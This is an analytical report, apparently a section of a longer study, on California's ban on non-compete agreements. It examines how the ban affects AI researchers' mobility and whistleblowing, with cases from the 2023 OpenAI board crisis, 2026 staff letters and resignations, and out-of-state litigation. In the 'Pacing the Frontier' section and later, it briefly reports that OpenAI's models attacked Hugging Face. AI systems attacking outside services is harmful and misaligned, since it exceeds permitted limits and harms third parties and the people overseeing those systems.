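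Suppose she also has $2 million of unvested equity, which she forfeits if she leaves for any reason. That adds $600,000 to the expected loss, no matter how quickly she finds work.

| | One month out of work | Twelve months out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only | $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Pay and $2 million of unvested equity | $625,000 | $900,000 |

The ban saves her $275,000 in both rows. That is 92% of her expected loss if she stands to lose only pay, but 31% if she also stands to lose equity. A non-compete ban matters most to employees who rely on their salaries, while the equity terms matter more to researchers with large share awards. A rule that let a dismissed whistleblower keep her unvested shares would be worth up to $600,000 to her, more than twice as much as the ban.

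The example leaves out three things. A competitor that wants her may replace some of the equity she forfeits. If it replaced half, her expected loss with one month out of work would fall from $625,000 to $325,000. Competitors can make such offers promptly only where they are free to hire her. But they may hesitate to hire someone who reported her last employer. If her search took six months as a result, her expected loss on pay alone would be $150,000, and the ban would save her about half as much as it would with a one-month search. She might also win damages for retaliation, which could reduce the loss, but only years later.

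### Evidence that the ban makes people move

The best-known argument for the ban's importance compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology corridor outside Boston. The two grew from similar origins, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead. In 1994 AnnaLee Saxenian credited its culture of start-ups and frequent job changes. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law helped create that culture because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't, so Californian engineers moved between firms and took their know-how with them. The argument is plausible, but two regions can differ in many ways unrelated to contracts.

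*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested the claim with data on how often college-educated men changed employers. Men in Silicon Valley's computer industry did so more often than men in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law plays some part, since those clusters share the law but not Silicon Valley's culture. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The ban seems to permit mobility without causing it, and people use the freedom mostly where rivals compete hard for their skills, as they do in AI research. The Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced?* reports that a man in California's computer industry is 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian,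 but that comparison mixes the effect of the industry with the effect of the law.

Michigan provides a cleaner test because legislators there repealed a ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of an antitrust reform. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to trace inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with states that continued not to enforce non-competes. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. It fell more among inventors who specialised in a narrow field or whose skills were most useful to their current employer. Many AI safety researchers are specialists of this kind.

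*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) studies migration after the same accident. Once Michigan began enforcing non-competes, more of its inventors left for states that did not, and the effect was strongest among those who collaborated most and whose patents had the most influence. If AI researchers behave the same way, the ban helps California keep the people who give it leverage over AI companies. But the inventors in these studies mostly worked in older industries, and an 8% change is small compared with the effect of a job offer worth millions of dollars.

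More recent studies find effects in the same direction. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues) found that after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and new hires' wages by 4%. In an experiment reported in *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026), two finance firms randomly varied the non-compete terms in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing the clause raised moves between the firms by 30–57% and workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12–16%. Many of the workers appeared not to know about the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended, which suggests that California was right to require individual notices.

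Staff already move often between AI companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. The figures don't include people's reasons for moving. DeepMind reportedly uses non-competes for some researchers, so these clauses may delay departures without preventing them. Even a prominent critic can change companies quickly. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he announced that he was joining Anthropic before the end of the month.

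### From mobility to speaking up

Economists have shown that workers complain less when losing their job would hurt them more. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination cases. Unfiled complaints can't be counted, so they measured the share of charges that the agency judged to have merit. If that share rises, people with weaker or less severe cases are probably staying silent.

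Between 2000 and 2016, each one-point rise in unemployment in a state and industry raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5–0.7%. The second test used North Carolina's decision to cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20. The share of charges with merit there rose by seven percentage points, an increase of more than 30% over the comparison states. The inference holds only if harassment itself did not become more severe when jobs were scarce.

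Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when states raised unemployment benefits, employees sent more safety complaints to the regulator. The regulator then found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not frivolous. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. A seminar abstract of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. A non-compete ban only shortens their time out of work, so its effect on reporting would presumably be smaller.

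Other research suggests that protecting workers who complain can save lives. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) examined the period when many states adopted a public policy exception to at-will employment. It found that the spread of this exception, which Devin Kim's wrongful termination claim also relies on, explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

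The last step is whether non-competes make losing a job worse. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) found that stricter enforcement lowers pay because it worsens workers' outside options. Together, these studies make it likely that banning non-competes somewhat increases reporting. But each study covers only part of the path from non-competes to reporting, and most of the workers studied earned far less than AI researchers. Someone earning $1 million a year would care little about an extra $185 a week, but might care a great deal about being shut out of her field for a year.

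Mobility could also reduce reporting. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of an organisation can respond to its decline by leaving or by complaining, and that easy exit can weaken complaint. A researcher who disapproves of her employer's testing might find it easier to take a job across town than to write to the attorney general. The company would lose her skills, but the state would not learn about the testing, and the colleagues who remained might be those least troubled by it. Whether mobility increases or reduces reporting probably depends on the person. Someone who wants to stay and change the company can object more safely if she knows she could find another job, while someone who has given up on it will probably leave.

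### Know-how that moves with people

The spread of knowledge that Gilson saw as Silicon Valley's advantage is more worrying when the knowledge concerns dangerous technology. A researcher who changes laboratories brings a sense of which training methods worked and which failed, even if she takes no documents. Competitors can then catch up faster, which leaves a company less time to delay a release for more testing. For example, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and built one of its strongest competitors. A year-long non-compete would probably have slowed them down.

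Mobility also spreads knowledge about safety. A company that hires an evaluator from a competitor learns how that competitor tests for dangerous capabilities, and may adopt its methods if they are better. There is no good measure of whether careful or reckless know-how spreads faster, but commercial pressure seems likely to favour whatever improves products.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Jeffers (2018), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, combined LinkedIn career histories with changes in how strictly states enforced non-competes. In knowledge-intensive sectors, stronger enforcement led to fewer departures and fewer new firms, but more investment by existing firms. That suggests a ban could produce more AI start-ups while giving established laboratories slightly less reason to invest. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign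 that removing non-competes caused information to leak, and could rule out even small effects. However, the freelance recruiters they studied also signed confidentiality agreements and had much less to reveal than someone who had trained a frontier model.

A state that restored non-competes to slow the race between laboratories would also make dismissal worse for employees who objected to how their laboratory was run. Limits on what companies may train or release would address the danger more directly, without that effect.

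### Trade-secret suits

Other laws give employers some of the protection that a non-compete would. A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and both California and federal law let the company sue anyone who takes or misuses one. *Edwards* expressly left open whether a non-compete might be valid if it was necessary to protect trade secrets.

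In some states, a court can keep someone out of a new job without proof that she took anything, on the ground that she could hardly avoid using her former employer's trade secrets there. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow of Inevitable Disclosure*, call this doctrine a more insidious threat to mobility than the contracts legislators have focused on. A California court of appeal rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would create a non-compete after the fact. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids courts to block a new job merely because of what a person knows.

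A California employer therefore needs evidence that someone took or threatened to misuse its secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its files. While in force, the order restricted him as much as a non-compete would have, but it was based on allegations about his own conduct.

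The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself. xAI alleges that OpenAI hired its former staff to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for building data centres quickly, and OpenAI denies this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that version of the complaint because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to file another. Suits like these probably deter others from moving, since even a successful defence costs money and can require an engineer to hand over personal devices. Employees can reduce the risk by taking no files, but a whistleblower may want to keep documents that prove her account.

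Federal law makes her immune from trade-secret liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 lets covered employees report dangers that break no law, which the federal immunity does not cover. SB 53 itself would give a covered employee a defence, but a company could still sue her and make her prove it.

Confidentiality agreements also remain lawful in California. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that they discourage people from voicing concerns and changing jobs, even if the employer never enforces them. But in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California court of appeal refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in his field. An AI company that defined everything a researcher had learned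 about training models as confidential might face the same objection.

### Work visas

Many AI researchers in California are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their employment. After a dismissal, holders of the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally have 60 days to find an employer willing to file a petition for them, obtain another immigration status or leave the country. Those also waiting for permanent residence may have to repeat part of the process with a new employer, and applicants born in India or China often wait many years already.

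The ban matters more to these researchers than to citizens. It could let the researcher in the example find a job in a month and stay, whereas a twelve-month non-compete would last well beyond her 60 days. But if the search took three months instead of one, she might have to leave the country, while a citizen would lose only two more months' pay. She also has to consider her family, since a spouse's right to live in the country may depend on the same visa.

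Dahl and Knepper cite research by Grittner and Johnson, which found that Secure Communities, a federal immigration enforcement programme, made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and that injury rates then rose. The effect may be smaller for well-paid engineers with visas, who face less severe risks. But immigration risk probably discourages them from complaining too, and California can do little about it because immigration law is federal.

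### How the state can use the ban

Section 16600.1 treats an unlawful non-compete clause as unfair competition, so the attorney general and other public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted every contract separately, a company that put the clause in 1,300 contracts, about the number of staff Anthropic had in the Bay Area in January 2026, could owe $3.25 million, more than three times SB 53's maximum penalty. The penalty could matter to a company that reused its London contracts in San Francisco unchanged. But companies have little reason to include a clause they can't enforce, and the penalty gives the state no leverage over those that leave it out.

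The state cannot adjust the ban to put pressure on a particular company. The ban applies to accountants and hairdressers as much as to AI researchers, and it protects someone who leaves a careful laboratory for a careless one as well as someone who does the opposite. If OpenAI ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general could not respond by making its staff freer to leave, because they are already free to do so. The ban strengthens employees and the competitors who want to hire them, without giving officials a decision to make.

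The legislature wrote California's ban on non-compete agreements into general law, and employees can enforce it themselves. This benefits employees because a governor who wanted to keep AI companies in the state could enforce SB 53 leniently but couldn't trade away the ban.

The legislature has more room to reduce the costs that the ban leaves in place. For example, it could amend SB 53 so that a covered employee's equity keeps vesting while a court considers her claim. Unlike the ban, that rule would apply only to AI companies, and it would reduce the largest cost the researcher weighs.

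## Staff pressure at OpenAI in 2023 and across AI companies in 2026

Employees who are free to join a competitor can threaten to do so, and when hundreds make that threat together, they may be able to overrule the people who run the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used this threat to overrule the directors responsible for keeping the company to its mission.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman called the two responses to an organisation's decline "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining). One of his examples was the Nigerian state railway, which ran badly for years although shippers could send their goods by road. He had expected competition from lorries to force the railway to improve, but the customers who cared most about reliable service switched to lorries, and the managers no longer had to listen to them.

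Hirschman also thought that voice works better when people can leave, because managers pay more attention to someone whose departure would hurt them. Whether easy exit helps or harms therefore depends on whether the most dissatisfied people complain before they leave. He believed that loyalty to the organisation often keeps people there long enough to complain.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive if they thought he endangered it. On 17 November four directors voted to dismiss Altman. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a report for the others in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely,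 according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In public the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. On Monday employees wrote to the directors that they might move to Microsoft "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. Nearly 500 had signed when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* appeared. By the end of the day 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

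The directors held out for one more day. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were also considering legal action, and that some talked of writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to push the directors into resigning. But the investors' shares would have been worth little without the staff, so even these threats depended partly on whether employees would really leave.

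### Why the directors believed the threat

Threatening to resign is easy, and the directors were at first prepared to find out whether the staff meant it. Microsoft's offer to hire them made that much riskier. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that hiring Altman's team and matching its pay and shares could have cost nearly $25 billion. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives the figure as up to $29 billion. The lower estimate averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although much of it would presumably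 have gone to Altman and other senior people.

Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could probably have continued much the same work. OpenAI would have struggled to accuse them of taking secrets that Microsoft already had a right to use.

Because California voids non-compete agreements, the board could not warn staff that leaving would keep them out of the field for a year, which would have been its most obvious reply. In 2023, employers in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, could generally enforce a non-compete of up to 18 months against anyone earning more than about $117,000, and OpenAI's researchers earned far more than that.

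Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that he extended the offer to employees on American visas.

The threat may still have been partly a bluff. Best of AI's summary of Business Insider's reporting describes it as largely a bluff, because most employees had no real interest in working for Microsoft. Staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). But the directors could not know how many would leave, and losing even half the staff in a week might have ruined the company.

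### What the staff stood to gain

When the board removed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without him. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that it was back on track once he had returned, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real division would have been very uneven, since long-serving staff held more shares and outside investors could also sell.

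Money was therefore a strong motive, but not the only one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to AI safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Some employees felt pressed to sign. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked standing out to a chief executive who might soon return. The 97% figure probably overstates how many employees actively wanted Altman back.

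The staff had reasonable complaints about the board. It had not properly explained the dismissal to them, and Nadella could not get a clear answer either. Employees also understandably objected to the directors telling the company's leaders that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". But that was a defensible reading of the directors' duty, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might prefer no company to a reckless one.

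Whether or not OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Altman, they had the legal authority to do it, and the staff made that authority unusable. The 2023 case complicates the hope that stronger employees will make AI companies more careful, because the employees used their power against the board set up to restrain the company. Employees' leverage serves whatever most of the hard-to-replace staff want at the time, which may be a safety test, a share sale or a popular boss.

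The new board was less likely to remove Altman again. Nadella testified that he had objected to some candidates and proposed mostly general business leaders, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Microsoft had no formal right to choose directors, and the outgoing board made the appointments. The trial ended in a verdict for Altman, which Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

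### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about the industry as a whole. They published it days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and it soon had more than 1,200 signatories. They worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, a laboratory led partly by former OpenAI staff, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

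Many of the letter's signatories were senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and one of them, Encode, had co-sponsored SB 53.

The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, make demands of their employers, or threaten to leave.

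The letter's request was modest enough to attract people with differing views. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government became involved.

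OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the article appeared.

Neither endorsement committed the companies to slow any project. On the day of Gold's report, Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. He was discussing the models behind that attack, so the incident may have influenced him more than the letter did. Governor Newsom's November policy paper includes a power to cap self-improving AI, which is close to what the signatories wanted, although they had addressed Washington. The paper also followed the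 attack on Hugging Face and the state's suit against OpenAI, and its text doesn't show how much the letter contributed.

The 2023 letter gave staff much more leverage than *Pacing the Frontier* did in 2026. In 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI made a specific demand with a deadline. The early signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would have made up about 12% of the roughly 9,800 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, even if they had all worked at those two companies. Researchers were probably a much larger share of the signatories than of the workforce, which gives the letter more weight than that percentage suggests. But a chief executive who signed it could still ignore it without losing staff.

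California law gave the signatories some protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to fire them to influence those activities. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly enough to include promoting a cause. A petition to the federal government should qualify, so a junior researcher in San Francisco who signed was protected even though she had reported no violation. She may not have needed the protection, since her company's leaders also signed.

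### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

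Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. In the longer thread reproduced in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote of his two employers that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risk to civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered that a gamble no private company should take. He was hopeful that American laboratories could agree on a pace, but less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by urging other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

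Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger, who stayed in his job, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Coxon gave up a great deal of money when he resigned, and because he left the industry altogether, no competitor would replace his salary or shares. Start-ups commonly let no equity vest until an employee has been there for a year, and if Anthropic follows that practice, he left before any of his vested. Anthropic reported $98.2 billion in outstanding options for June 2026, or about $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 staff it had in September. A recent recruit would have held much less than the average,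 but Coxon resigned while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Politicians took several steps on AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned, but the evidence that he influenced them is weak. Newsom signed California's AI auditing bills within days, but the legislature had passed them before Coxon wrote anything, since it must finish passing bills by 31 August in even-numbered years. At most he made a veto less likely. In October the state Senate and the New York City Council held hearings on AI risk, and in November Newsom proposed further legislation. By then lawmakers had also had months to react to the attack on Hugging Face, which would have given them reason enough to act. Stronger evidence of Coxon's influence would be an official who cited him as the reason for a change of position, or a bill that was rewritten after he spoke. Coxon himself accepted that his resignation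 would not slow the AI race.

Hirschman's account helps to explain why Coxon left so publicly. Unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread, a researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone cannot escape the harm by leaving. Hirschman argued that in such cases, leaving makes most sense as a way to fight the harm from outside. He also noticed that people in this position often stay too long, because they tell themselves that things would be worse without them. Coxon described much the same reasoning among his colleagues at Anthropic.

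### Whether easy exit strengthens voice

The staff pressure at OpenAI in 2023 is good evidence that employees have more influence when they can easily leave. The staff had other jobs to go to and could leave together, and the board gave way without anyone having to leave. It helped that almost all of them made the same demand. A safety team of thirty people with the same job offers could not have put nearly as much pressure on the directors, and might have put none on Altman.

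The later history of OpenAI's safety staff supports Hirschman's worry. After Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the safety team he had helped to lead. When the company later closed Campbell's team too, about half its members left rather than take another job there. Anthropic's founders, who were among the people most likely to object, had left in 2020 and 2021, so they were not at OpenAI in 2023 to sign the letter or speak for the board. Nobody can say whether they would have changed the result, but a few dozen respected researchers on the directors' side might have made the staff look less united.

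Many of these people also moved to Anthropic, where objecting is easier. Leaving took the place of protest while a better employer seemed to exist. Hubinger could say publicly that Anthropic had no adequate plan and keep his job there. Coxon joined from OpenAI, and his move drew little notice. He spoke out only when he saw no more careful employer to join. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, he had come to believe that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

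In these cases, easy exit seems to strengthen voice when many people threaten to leave together and want the same thing. When people leave one at a time, easy exit mostly moves objectors from one company to another, and the state learns little unless they explain their reasons, as Coxon did. Three episodes are weak evidence for a general rule, and they leave out everyone who disagreed but neither left nor spoke up.

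### California law or scarce researchers

California's ban on non-competes mattered most in 2023. Without it, the directors could have threatened to sue, and Microsoft would have had to consider months of litigation or a year of paying people not to work. That might have given the board time to explain itself, but it probably wouldn't have saved the board, since engineers barred from joining a competitor could still have refused to work for directors they had rejected.

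The non-compete ban made no difference to Coxon's last departure, because a non-compete would not have stopped him from leaving the industry. He could criticise Anthropic largely because of its voluntary promises about non-disparagement clauses. *Pacing the Frontier* depended little on the ban or on anyone's market value, since nobody threatened to leave.

Microsoft was willing to spend an estimated $25 billion in a weekend because OpenAI's staff had scarce skills, and no statute could have created that scarcity. Scarcity can also change much faster than the law. Microsoft's estimate was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. By May 2026 the valuation was $852 billion, and the same share would be about $248 billion, for a workforce roughly six times as large. Several competitors could divide the staff between them, but no single company could easily match Microsoft's promise of jobs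 for everyone, which the directors had found so hard to dismiss.

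## Where California's employment law stops: the Hermalyn case and Google DeepMind in London

Researchers with scarce skills can bargain with an AI company wherever they live, but California's employment laws protect them only if their case has some connection to the state. Courts have not settled which connections are enough. The answer can depend on which court hears a case first, or on which city a manager was visiting when he dismissed someone.

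### An executive moves to Los Angeles

Michael Hermalyn was a senior executive at DraftKings, a sports-betting company based in Massachusetts, and lived in New Jersey. His contract, which specified Massachusetts law, barred him from working for a competitor for a year after he left. In early 2024 he moved to Los Angeles to join the Californian subsidiary of a rival, Fanatics. DraftKings sued him in federal court in Massachusetts, where the judge ordered him not to compete with DraftKings anywhere in the United States for a year. He appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, and lost. Its ruling, *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024), is now the leading decision on whether someone can escape a non-compete agreement by moving to California.

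The appeal depended on which state's law applied. A federal court hearing a contract dispute between citizens of different states uses the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, and Massachusetts courts usually apply the law named in the contract. To avoid Massachusetts law, Hermalyn had to show that applying it would offend a fundamental policy of California, that California had a "materially greater interest" in the question, and that California law would have governed if the contract had not specified which law applied. The judges assumed that he could show the first and third, but ruled against him on California's interest.

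Hermalyn relied on *Oxford Global Resources v. Hernandez* (2018), in which the highest court of Massachusetts applied California law despite a contract clause choosing Massachusetts law. But Hernandez had signed his contract in California, worked there, and then joined a competitor there. Hermalyn worked for DraftKings mainly from New Jersey and New York, never from California, and travelled to Massachusetts at least 25 times in two and a half years. Any harm to DraftKings would also occur in Massachusetts.

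The First Circuit also gave weight to a 2018 Massachusetts statute, which came too late to affect *Oxford*. A legislator had proposed a California-style ban in 2009, and business leaders had promised to leave the state if it passed. After years of bargaining, the legislature banned non-competes for lower-level workers and generally limited them to a year for everyone else. The judges would not treat California's policy as materially more important than another state's carefully negotiated compromise. Other courts could reason the same way, because many states now have statutes on non-competes, and each gives a court a reason to prefer local law.

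Hermalyn also asked the court to exempt California from the order, so that he could at least work in Los Angeles. The judges refused because California bans online sports betting, so his customers would be in other states and he would be doing from Los Angeles the job the order barred. A researcher who trained models in San Francisco for customers everywhere would probably be refused too.

He had meanwhile sued DraftKings in California. According to a Reuters report in XM's *Court skeptical of ex-DraftKings exec's appeal of Fanatics work restrictions*, a Los Angeles judge concluded that he was likely to win under California law but declined to issue an order in his favour, because it would in effect have halted the Massachusetts case. California's Supreme Court had urged that kind of restraint in *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002), which held that a California court should not have stopped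 an employer from suing in Minnesota over a similar clause. The two sides settled in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, Ex-VP Settle Suit Over Company Secrets, Noncompete* (2024). Most of the contractual year had passed by then.

The case leaves the ban intact for people who already work in California. A San Francisco researcher who leaves a Boston company's local office resembles Hernandez, and even a Massachusetts court would probably refuse to enforce her non-compete. Recruits from other states are at risk, and a San Francisco laboratory can't promise them that California law will void their non-competes. The Massachusetts statute bars employers from enforcing a non-compete against someone they dismissed without cause, so a researcher fired for reporting a danger might escape the clause, but a colleague who resigned in protest would not.

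### What Section 16600.5 can do in other states

Hermalyn pointed to Section 16600.5, which is written to void non-competes wherever the parties signed them, and to California's other 2024 laws. But the First Circuit noted that the committee that drafted them had conceded that they "cannot dictate to courts outside of its jurisdiction". The judges neither applied the section nor held it invalid, because their own rules had already led them to another state's law.

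The section is more effective as a threat, because a company with offices in California has to take seriously the possibility that an employee will sue there, even while it is winning a case elsewhere.

Lawyers have read the section in at least three ways, according to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* (2025). On the narrowest reading, it protects people who signed a non-compete elsewhere and later came to live or work in California, as Hermalyn did. On another, it binds employers based in California wherever their staff live. This reading matters most for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and employ people in many places. The broadest reading would let anyone sue in California, even if neither the employee nor the employer had any connection with the state.

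Federal judges in California have been reluctant to apply the section to workers outside the state. In *Bowser v. Foundation Building Materials*, a Tennessee resident sued his California employer. The judge moved the case to Tennessee and doubted that the section covered someone who had neither worked in California nor looked for a job there. In *Poer v. FTI Consulting*, a Nevada employee of a Maryland company also lost, but the judge remarked that the section implicitly concerned "a California-based employer", which gives some support to remote employees of San Francisco companies. An employer could also argue that the Constitution forbids states from burdening interstate commerce by regulating contracts made and performed elsewhere.

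A federal appeals court outside California has since gone further, reviving a claim under Section 16600.5 in August 2025. Lisa Carrandi signed a non-compete in Georgia, later moved to California while still working for the same company, and then joined a competitor. When the company sued her in Georgia, she counterclaimed under Section 16600.5. Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application* explains that her claim survived because the contract's Georgia clause covered only rights under the agreement itself, and her claim came from a statute. The judges did not decide which state's law governed the claim, and employers can avoid the same result by writing a broader clause.

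In *BioSkryb Genomics v. AClarity Genomics*, a North Carolina biotechnology company sued a co-founder, Jason West, under contract terms that barred him from soliciting its staff and customers. West worked in North Carolina, but his contract chose California law, and he counterclaimed under Section 16600.5. In June 2026 a North Carolina judge ruled for him on liability, according to Seyfarth (2026). The company had held board meetings in California and sent West there at least 25 times, which gave the parties a reasonable basis for choosing California law. The judge also found the section's wording clear enough to apply outside California.

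Hermalyn had made the same number of trips to Massachusetts, and in both cases the travel supported applying the law named in the contract. An out-of-state employee of a San Francisco lab should therefore check which law her contract chooses. If the company used its California template everywhere, it may have accidentally extended the ban to her.

### Employees with their own lawyers

A company could try to escape California's ban on noncompetes by making its San Francisco staff agree to another state's law and courts. Section 925 of the Labor Code, which limits xAI's options in Devin Kim's suit, normally lets employees void such a term. It didn't help Hermalyn, who lived outside California when he signed.

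California's *Labor Code section 925* does not apply to an employee who was "in fact individually represented by legal counsel" in negotiating which courts would hear disputes or which law would apply. Legislators presumably thought that such a person could look after herself. A junior engineer who signs a standard contract falls outside this exception, but a senior researcher with a package worth millions of dollars may well hire a lawyer, and whether the exception applies then depends on what the lawyer did. The law firm Carter Ledyard thinks a take-it-or-leave-it contract is unlikely to qualify, and is less sure about one that a lawyer reviewed without negotiating any particular term. It suggests that employers who want the exception advise the employee to hire a lawyer and offer to pay the fees.

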